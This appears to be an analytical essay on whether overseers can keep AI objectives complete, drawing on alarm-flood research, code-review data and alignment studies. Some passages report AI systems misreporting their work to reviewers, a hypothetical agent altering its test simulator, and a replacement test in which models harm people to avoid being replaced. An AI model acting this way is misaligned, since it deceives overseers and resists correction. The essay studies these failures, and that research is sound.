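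Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method always leads to the best possible state, given the usual diminishing returns. The method also simplifies the objective, which never contains more than one trade-off. But the overseer still has to rank every attribute to find the top and bottom of the list.

An AI system that avoids unwanted side effects would probably be hard to build, because the set of attributes it must not affect is likely large and unknown. People can tell it to leave an attribute unchanged only if they have thought of that attribute. Researchers have tried to get round this by limiting how much a system changes the world overall. Such a limit could protect attributes that nobody has listed, but it would also prevent changes that people would welcome.

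### Can people list what they want?

So far, the overseer has known all the attributes but has not had room to mention them all. Suppose instead that the overseer of the recommendation service has never thought of well-being, and the system takes resources only from well-being. Revenue and engagement rise from 1 to about 5, and diversity stays at 7. The total of the three attributes the overseer knows about rises throughout, from 9 to 17.1. True utility rises from 16 to 19.4, then falls to 17.1 as well-being drops to zero.

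The overseer applied the rule correctly. Revenue and engagement had higher sensitivities than diversity throughout, so revising the objective seemed unnecessary.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how completely people can list their own objectives. They asked MBA students to write down what had mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then saw a list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked which of these they had already written down. Finally, they ranked their ten most important.

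The 62 students with usable answers wrote down an average of 7.4 objectives, then recognized another 7.6 on the prepared list. Seventy-one percent of the students had left out at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had left out the most important one.

In a second experiment, executive MBA students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. This time, 79% had missed at least one of their top five and 35% had missed the most important one. The first experiment may have understated the problem, perhaps because its students gave extra importance to objectives they had just thought of.

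More time did not solve the problem. In a third experiment, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. On average, they still came up with only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked.

A prepared list could also lead people to tick things that merely sound sensible. To check for this, Bond and colleagues added an objective that no student had mentioned, "allows me to mentor other employees", when the students rated importance. It scored 2.9 on a nine-point scale, while the objectives students had overlooked averaged 6.8 and the ones they had thought of averaged 7.4. So the students were not approving everything they saw, and most of what they had missed mattered to them.

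The experiments don't show that students with incomplete lists chose worse schools or internships. An overseer's position also differs somewhat, because a running system has visible effects that may serve as reminders. But those reminders come only after an attribute has begun to get worse, and only if someone sees the effect and connects it with the objective.

Combining several people's lists of objectives gives a more complete list. In the 1990s, Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the aims of Seagate's new software company. Together they named 39 objectives, but on average each named only 36% of them, even after an hour's interview and a chance to correct the list. Going by the paper's counts of how many executives named each objective, two executives picked at random would have named about 58% of the objectives between them, three about 72% and six about 90%.

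These percentages are probably too favourable, because the total of 39 includes only objectives that at least one of the 12 executives mentioned. Three of the objectives came from a single executive each, so a thirteenth executive might well have added more.

### Asking for what is missing

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for prompts that would help people identify their objectives. They asked 94 students to list what mattered in choosing a poster, and then asked why they had left things out. About half of those who gave usable answers said they had concentrated on too few aspects of the decision, and just over a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

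In the main test, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship, an average of 6.4 each. The experimenters then divided them into six groups and gave each group a different prompt to add more. Five of the prompts began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt.

| Prompt | Objectives added on average | Share who added any |
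|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Asking students to check their lists achieved very little. Most apparently thought their lists were complete until they read otherwise. Those asked for more objectives found more, and students rated these as highly as the objectives they had listed first.

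Category headings added little once students had read the warning. In an earlier experiment, students who saw headings before their first attempt wrote more objectives but later recognized just as many that they had missed. Students who saw four sample objectives did not write significantly more of their own, and they overlooked more of the ones on the prepared list. Bond and colleagues suggest that the samples kept students thinking of similar objectives.

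Even after the successful prompts, students found many more relevant objectives on the prepared list. An overseer would therefore do well to write a list alone, try to double it, and only then compare it with other people's lists or a long prepared one, because seeing others' ideas first may narrow the search. This suits a planned review better than an emergency, because the overseer may not have time for it while the system is doing damage.

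### Adding the right thing for the wrong reason

An overseer who notices a missing attribute also has to know why it matters. Suppose a plant's equipment keeps breaking down, and the overseer adds "hours of maintenance" to the objective. People want maintenance because it keeps the plant running, but a system rewarded for every hour of it could keep the plant under maintenance permanently.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how small such a mistake can be. In its example, a system waits in an ordinary state that earns nothing, takes a step with a reward of −1, then collects a large reward and starts waiting again. If the large reward is 1,000 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full cycle averages 102 steps, and a system that keeps repeating it earns about 9.8 per step.

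Suppose the overseer gives the costly step a credit of 50, one-twentieth of the final reward, to encourage the system to take it. The full cycle then earns about 10.3 per step under the faulty objective, while staying at the costly step earns 50 per step. The system therefore stays there, and its true result is a loss of 1 at every step, which is the worst possible outcome.

Failures of this kind are severe only when the system can rarely reach the real goal but can keep carrying out the means to it. Marklund and colleagues prove the result for their three-state example and expect it to apply more widely. They also show that a common way of learning objectives from people's choices can cause the same confusion. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or may only want to stay healthy, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone.

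### When the list keeps growing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the number of attributes fixed. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it grows quickly when an AI system gets more tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's accounts. Each tool brings at least one new question about quality, namely whether the system uses it correctly. Some pairs of tools bring another, for example whether the system should have passed a figure from the browser into the accounts. With *T* tools, if a share *α* of the pairs interact, the number of qualities to check is at least

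*T* + *αT*(*T* − 1) / 2

If one pair in ten interacts, 5 tools have at least 6 qualities to check, 20 tools have 39 and 100 tools have 595. An evaluator who checks one quality per tool would cover 83% of the qualities with 5 tools, 51% with 20 and 17% with 100. The evaluator's effort would have to grow roughly with the square of the number of tools to keep up.

Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system, Wang and Huang's gives some weight to qualities that nobody checks, but it still puts too little effort into them. If 80% of its behaviour follows the evaluation and 20% follows what people really want, an unchecked quality gets only a fifth of its proper weight. Wang and Huang expect a "Red Queen effect", in which training fixes old omissions while new tools create more, so the overseer works constantly without getting ahead.

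The falling coverage follows from their assumptions, but their claim that the system's behaviour must therefore get steadily worse is less well supported. They base it on a theorem showing that incomplete evaluation causes some distortion, which doesn't establish that less coverage always causes more. They also count every quality equally, although many of the 595 may hardly matter. They analyse only a single period, so the Red Queen effect is a prediction they leave for later work to model.

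A longer list also makes it harder for people and AI systems to agree. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers *N* participants, some human and some AI, who exchange messages until they roughly agree on the value of *M* objectives. If each task has at most *D* possible states, the number of messages they need is at most on the order of

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷ / (*ε*²*δ*²)

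where *ε* is the disagreement they will tolerate and *δ* is the chance of failing to get that close. Going from five objectives to twenty multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 64. Adding a second person to one person and one system multiplies them by about 2 and 17. Pooling people's lists therefore has a possible cost, although these are upper limits and the participants may need far fewer messages.

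*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that once there are enough objectives or participants, reaching agreement takes extra work that no amount of computing power or rationality can remove. The paper recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where safety is most at stake, because people who spread their attention evenly can easily miss rare and very harmful ones.

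Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe without any revision. They study objectives that judge a system only by the outcomes it produces, and find that the number of bits needed is at least

*d* / *p*

Here *d* reflects how much information it takes to single out a safe outcome, and *p* is the best average chance a capable system has of bringing about any particular outcome. Dividing by *p* allows for unreachable outcomes. If only one in a million is reachable, the objective has to identify about a million safe outcomes to be reasonably likely to include one the system can achieve.

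Marklund and colleagues consider this requirement prohibitive, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Whether it is prohibitive depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If the safety threshold is 0.5 on their scale and a system with an unrelated objective would score about 0.01, *d* is only 2.3 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the minimum is then 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes. Their main theorem assumes that knowing one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that there would still be very many groups.

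Their argument for revision doesn't depend on the exact number. They imagine a coding system that runs an electricity grid with the objective of reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and then alters the simulator meant to test its work. Once engineers notice this, they can change the objective to rule it out, but they can't list every such failure in advance.

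If the objective can change while the system runs, the overseer can correct what the system does, the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn from its surroundings what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect all three to reduce how much people have to specify at the start. They leave open the question of when continual revision would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

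## Whether the control-room evidence carries over to AI objectives

The argument that overseers will fall behind, as operators do in an alarm flood, has three premises:

- A person can deal with only so many signals in a given time.
- Omissions produce signals faster as AI systems do more.
- Every signal needs a person's judgement.

A signal is anything that might reveal an omission, such as a complaint, an odd log entry or a question from the system. If all three premises hold and the number of overseers stays the same, signals will eventually arrive faster than the overseers can judge them, and revisions to the objective will fall behind.

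The arithmetic is the same as for a queue of alarms. If *r* signals arrive each week, each takes *h* hours to judge and the overseer has *H* hours, the backlog grows whenever

*rh* > *H*

An overseer who has 20 hours a week and needs half an hour per signal can review 40 signals a week. If 50 arrive each week, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 520 after a year. The argument fails if the number of signals per week (*r*) stops growing, or if software and better methods reduce the hours needed per signal (*h*) quickly enough.

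### People who check AI output

People who supervise coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer, already run into the limit on attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

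The approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Because the agent waits for an answer, nobody faced a flood of requests. The testers were more like operators whose alarms are nearly all false, so their results bear more on the share of signals that need no action than on how fast signals can arrive.

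Code review is a better test of volume. In many software teams, a colleague reads each code change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer. The developers reached the goal after ten months.

| | Before | After |
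|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times. Based on the shares in the table, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, so the amount of careful review grew little faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Approvals without comment and AI reviews accounted for most of the increase, and the number of changes with no human review grew to about nine times its earlier level.

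Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. At 46% of the earlier rate, 2.8 times as many lines would receive about 1.3 times as many comments in total. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall average, but it suggests that reviewers may be working as hard as before and spreading their attention over more code.

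*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the accepted open-source changes made by a person with an AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

The limit on attention therefore carries over, but the figure of ten alarms in ten minutes does not. Judging a code change or a complaint can take anything from seconds to days, so an overseer's limit has to be measured in hours of work.

### Do busier systems reveal more omissions?

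Problems don't necessarily grow as fast as output. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, even though AI wrote about 90% of the changes by the end. Reversals, their measure of trouble here, increased by a factor of 1.4 per developer, while total changes per developer increased by a factor of 1.8.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Reversals are a coarse measure, though, because they miss undiscovered flaws and code that works but is hard to maintain. People were also reading less of the code, so they may have noticed fewer of the problems that would lead them to reverse a change.

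A large number of signals can also make revising the objective look like more work than it is. If 300 neighbours complain about night-time noise, the overseer needs to add only one attribute, just as an operator needs to restart only one pump after 24 alarms. In the long run, the amount of work depends on how often new omissions appear.

Suppose a system starts with 40 omissions, and each month overseers find and repair a fifth of those that remain. They repair eight in the first month and fewer than one in the twelfth, and eventually repair nearly all of them as long as the system and its surroundings stay the same. If new tools and tasks add five omissions a month, the number undiscovered settles at 25, and the overseers repair five every month. They fall behind only if omissions appear faster than they can repair them.

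So the premise holds only if omissions keep appearing faster, and the evidence for this is weak. Wang and Huang's formula predicts it for systems that keep gaining tools, but predicting how many things need checking doesn't show how many will go wrong. Marklund and colleagues concede that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They expect the danger to come from much more capable systems, so a good record with today's systems doesn't show that those will be safe.

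### Omissions that give no signal

An alarm depends on a measurement, and an attribute left out of the objective may not be measured. When community well-being falls in the recommendation service, no reading changes, and the proxy objective keeps rising. In the formula, *r* is close to zero, so the overseer seems to be keeping up easily.

Control rooms also have blind spots, such as the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island and the disabled gas alarm at Toledo. But both plants were full of instruments, and engineers knew that valve positions and gas leaks mattered. When an AI objective omits something, people may not know that there is anything to measure.

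The company that doubled its code changes is a mild example. Its target was the number of accepted changes, which measured the gain in speed but not the drop in human review. He and colleagues found the drop by analysing years of records. The drop may have done no harm, and the company deliberately moved some of the reviewing to AI. But if the thinner review causes trouble later, the count of accepted changes will not have shown the risk.

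One of the overseer's instruments may also be getting worse. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it for signs of a problem. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern that the written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. One of Anthropic's newer models is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

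Overseers can partly make up for missing signals by examining cases at random. If a problem affects a share *q* of cases, the chance of finding at least one in *n* independent cases is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Examining 90 cases gives a 99% chance of finding a problem that affects 5% of cases. This assumes that the person examining them would recognize the problem, which is doubtful when people leave half of their own goals off a list. Asking the people affected would often be better. For example, a plant's neighbours know about its noise even if the plant has no meter for it. Harm that is slow, or spread thinly over many people, may still go unreported.

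The alarm-flood argument therefore applies to only some of the ways revision could fail. An overseer can at least tell from a long queue that there is a problem, but can't tell from an empty one whether the objective is complete or badly incomplete.

### An optimizer uses the gap

A broken pump does damage along the pipes connected to it, and engineers can work out most of the consequences in advance. An optimizer, a system that searches for ways to raise its score, can find one with consequences that nobody predicted.

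Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. With an untrained controller, the robot falls over and lies there. A superintelligent controller pursuing an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world to achieve it. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe requires competence. A plant fault can also be catastrophic, but it doesn't adapt to the operator's response.

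The two cases also differ after a repair. Replacing the pump ends the fault, but when the overseer adds a penalty for noise to the plant's objective, the system stops waking the neighbours and still searches for easy ways to raise output. If the objective doesn't mention the river, the system may start discharging warmer water. In the recommendation example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that continued optimization eventually reduced utility whichever two of the four attributes the designers included.

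Repairs may also make the remaining omissions harder to find. Overseers fix conspicuous problems first, so the remaining ones tend to be those that few people notice or can measure. Fewer complaints could then mean either that the objective is improving or that the harm has moved somewhere less visible.

Unlike a pump in a control room, an AI system can also write a misleading account of its own work. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes AI systems whose reports convinced AI reviewers that the systems had completed work they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. These are one researcher's observations, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

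Unlike a pump, an AI system can also ask its overseer a question before it acts or explain an unexpected choice. The theory describes a system that pursues a fixed objective as far as possible, but people can limit how far a system goes. Marklund and colleagues show that a system with the right limit on its capability can produce valuable results without catastrophe, even though its objective is flawed. The overseer would still have to find that limit, and a company that profits from a more capable system has a reason to set it too high.

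### Can software take over the judging?

Software can handle many signals without a person. In the experiment, Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their judgement would have helped very little.

But people had decided in advance that the check should screen for commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It might stop an agent from deleting a database, but it probably wouldn't stop a production schedule that wakes the neighbours, because each command in that schedule is ordinary.

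Software can also repair known problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in another model, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas at the start didn't improve their results. Each behaviour already had a public test with a score, so the agents could measure their progress. An overseer has no such test for an omission that nobody has noticed.

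People therefore still have to decide whether a new kind of effect matters, but software could make this quicker. An AI system could draft a list of possible omissions, like the prepared list that reminded Bond's students of goals they had forgotten. The overseer would first write a list alone, and would then only have to judge each of the system's suggestions.

Automated help can also create work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI code reviewer. After adoption, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per change and 10% more changes. Contributors submitted more work at first, and automated accounts submitted more and larger changes. An assistant that suggests possible omissions could overload an overseer in the same way if it produces hundreds, most of them trivial.

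### Design work, teams and priorities

Revising an AI's objective may be more like reviewing alarm limits than responding to alarms. Conditions in the plant determine how long an operator has to respond, often a few minutes, whereas a team reviewing alarm limits can spend a week on one. If overseers can work at that pace, the finding that pipeline operators fell behind at 30 alarms in ten minutes has little bearing on them.

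Claude Code's users seem to engage more with larger decisions. The agent sometimes presents a whole plan for approval, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Some rejections may only reflect taste, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many mistakes users catch. But the difference suggests that people who approve commands by habit still read plans.

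The objection that setting an AI's objective is design work, unlike answering alarms, is persuasive when the system waits for the review or changes the world slowly. If the system runs continuously, the overseer has to revise the objective before the ranking of attributes changes, and with a fast enough system this becomes similar to answering alarms. Even without time pressure, reviewers may have to weigh more interacting attributes than the four or so that people can manage.

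Another objection is that teams can divide the work, as air traffic managers divide the sky into sectors. This works for gathering signals, because one person can follow noise while another follows energy use. Decisions are harder to divide, because the attributes compete for the same resources. If four people each monitor five of 20 attributes, only 40 of the 190 pairs belong to a single person, and the other 150 are split between two people. Most of those pairs may never conflict, but when two attributes do, someone has to weigh one against the other.

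A team can share understanding more easily. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent experts without AI help. No one has to understand everything, but for each important aspect, at least one team member must be able to answer questions. An oversight team could apply the same standard to the attributes in an objective and still have one person settle conflicts between those attributes.

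Operators can respond to the most urgent alarms first because engineers considered the consequences of each alarm beforehand. Attributes missing from an AI's objective have no assigned priorities because nobody has listed them. Overseers can still put urgent omissions first by ranking signals by how hard the damage would be to undo, which they can often judge before they know exactly what the objective left out.

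Computer security shows how much good sorting could achieve. Conklin and colleagues cite the security company Vectra AI, which reports that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them and consider 83% to be false. Teams therefore have time for about 1,480 alerts a day. Only about 760 of the 4,484 are real, so a team could handle every real alert if it knew which ones they were.

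Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician who watches a network of nearly a thousand devices while helping to track other vessels. A warning of hidden malicious software can appear in the same list as a notice about an outdated printer. They propose software that estimates how busy the crew is from records such as the boat's depth and the number of nearby vessels, and holds back minor alerts at busy times. The software would show alerts more readily when the boat is communicating with the outside, because an attack is more likely then. It is still a hypothesis that these records predict how well people review alerts.

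### Reasons in place of a longer list

An overseer could also explain to an AI system why the items on a list matter, so that it can work out what else belongs on it. Anthropic takes this approach with its Claude models. According to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does set. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to write such rules itself, and to act well in cases the rules don't cover. If this works, an explanation could save the overseer from revising the list many times.

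Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that explaining preferences to a model can change what it learns from the same examples. They first trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences, which fitted either explanation. The affordability copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American political positions.

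The same researchers then compared giving reasons for rules with making the list of rules longer. They started with five rules and either explained the values behind each one or divided it into many detailed subrules, keeping the two documents the same length. In the test, the model ran a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but the reasons did more to stop models from twisting their own rules to justify harm. In one model, this twisting fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules. In the other, it fell from 6% to zero with reasons and to 2% with subrules.

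In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) got similar results with older Claude models. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced its rate of harmful choices in such situations only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which an AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though these conversations were much less like the test.

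Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not behaviour in separate audits. For an overseer, this is like repairing an alarm and leaving the fault. The known problem stops appearing, and the overseer can no longer learn much from the score about untested problems.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on 230,000 documents, many of them fictional, about AIs that behaved well and why. The model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On realistic tasks where it acted as an agent, it did no better on average than a copy trained on stories of AIs behaving badly. OpenAI had left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Li and her co-authors found that documents and examples worked far better together than either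 alone, so the two results are compatible.

Anthropic's experience with its own models is also mixed. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has relied heavily on explanations, so this account from inside the company is a strong reason not to treat the successes as typical.

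These successes also concern acts such as blackmail and sabotage, which most people already recognize as wrong. To spare the neighbours, however, a system has to realize that something nobody mentioned matters. OpenAI's closest test gave models difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and engineering, and scored their concern for long-term effects and people's freedom to choose. The model trained on stories of bad behaviour scored higher than the one trained on stories of good behaviour, and OpenAI has no good explanation for such results.

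Giving a model reasons also changes the overseer's work, because checking whether the model has absorbed a reason requires testing it in unfamiliar situations, while anyone can read a list and see that noise is missing. For now, it makes sense to use both, since the list covers what people already know and the reasons may cover the rest.

### Which control-room practices transfer

A limit on each person's workload can carry over if somebody controls how fast the system works. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity along with output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a person. The overseer with 20 hours a week could in theory judge 40 signals. If performance drops once a person is busy more than 70% of the time, as the missile experiment suggested, 28 would be a better limit. That percentage comes from a very different job, so it is only a starting point.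 The overseer also needs time for random checks and for talking to people affected, because answering complaints won't uncover problems that nobody complains about.

Ranking alarms by priority carries over to AI objectives if people can tell how serious a signal may be before anyone has studied it, and if they can find out what the ranking hides. Conklin and colleagues propose recording every item the software handles alone and requiring the operator to review a sample, because an operator who sees only what the software selects may start to approve its choices automatically. These checks take time, so they have to count towards the load limit.

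Alarm rationalization requires a reason for every alarm, and the same requirement would help with attributes. The overseer would write down who cares about each attribute, why, what would show that it is getting worse, and how much of the other attributes it is worth. Asking why people want "hours of maintenance" would show that they really want a working plant. Trying to name the signs of a decline would reveal which attributes have no measurement.

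However, overseers should be much slower to remove attributes from an AI's objective than engineers are to remove alarms. Removing a useless alarm doesn't change how the underlying variable behaves, but removing an attribute from the objective gives the system an incentive to sacrifice it. Removal is safe only if the attribute doesn't matter, something else protects it, or someone monitors it and can restore it to the objective in time.

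A rule that people should stop when overloaded works best if its trigger doesn't depend on the overloaded person. Claude Code has a partial version of this. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. The trigger is clear, but the decision then falls to a person, and people did badly at this task in Anthropic's own experiment. Users may pay more attention after repeated blocks than they do to routine requests, but a stricter rule would pause the task until someone had reviewed it.

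Bodkin and colleagues propose a stronger version for AI research. If the people responsible for a piece of work couldn't explain it in an audit, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until they could. Auditors would give little notice so that nobody could learn the answers just beforehand. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. No leading AI company has tried the proposal, and a company that was behind a competitor would be under pressure to weaken it.

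A stop also has to leave the world in a safe state. Pausing a recommendation service for a day does little harm, but pausing software that runs an electricity grid could cause the outages the pause was meant to prevent, so the designers need a safe fallback before the system starts. A long queue cannot be the only trigger for a stop, because an omission that gives no signal never lengthens the queue. Overseers would have a chance to find such an omission if the system also paused on a schedule and restarted only after someone had reviewed its effects as well as its score.
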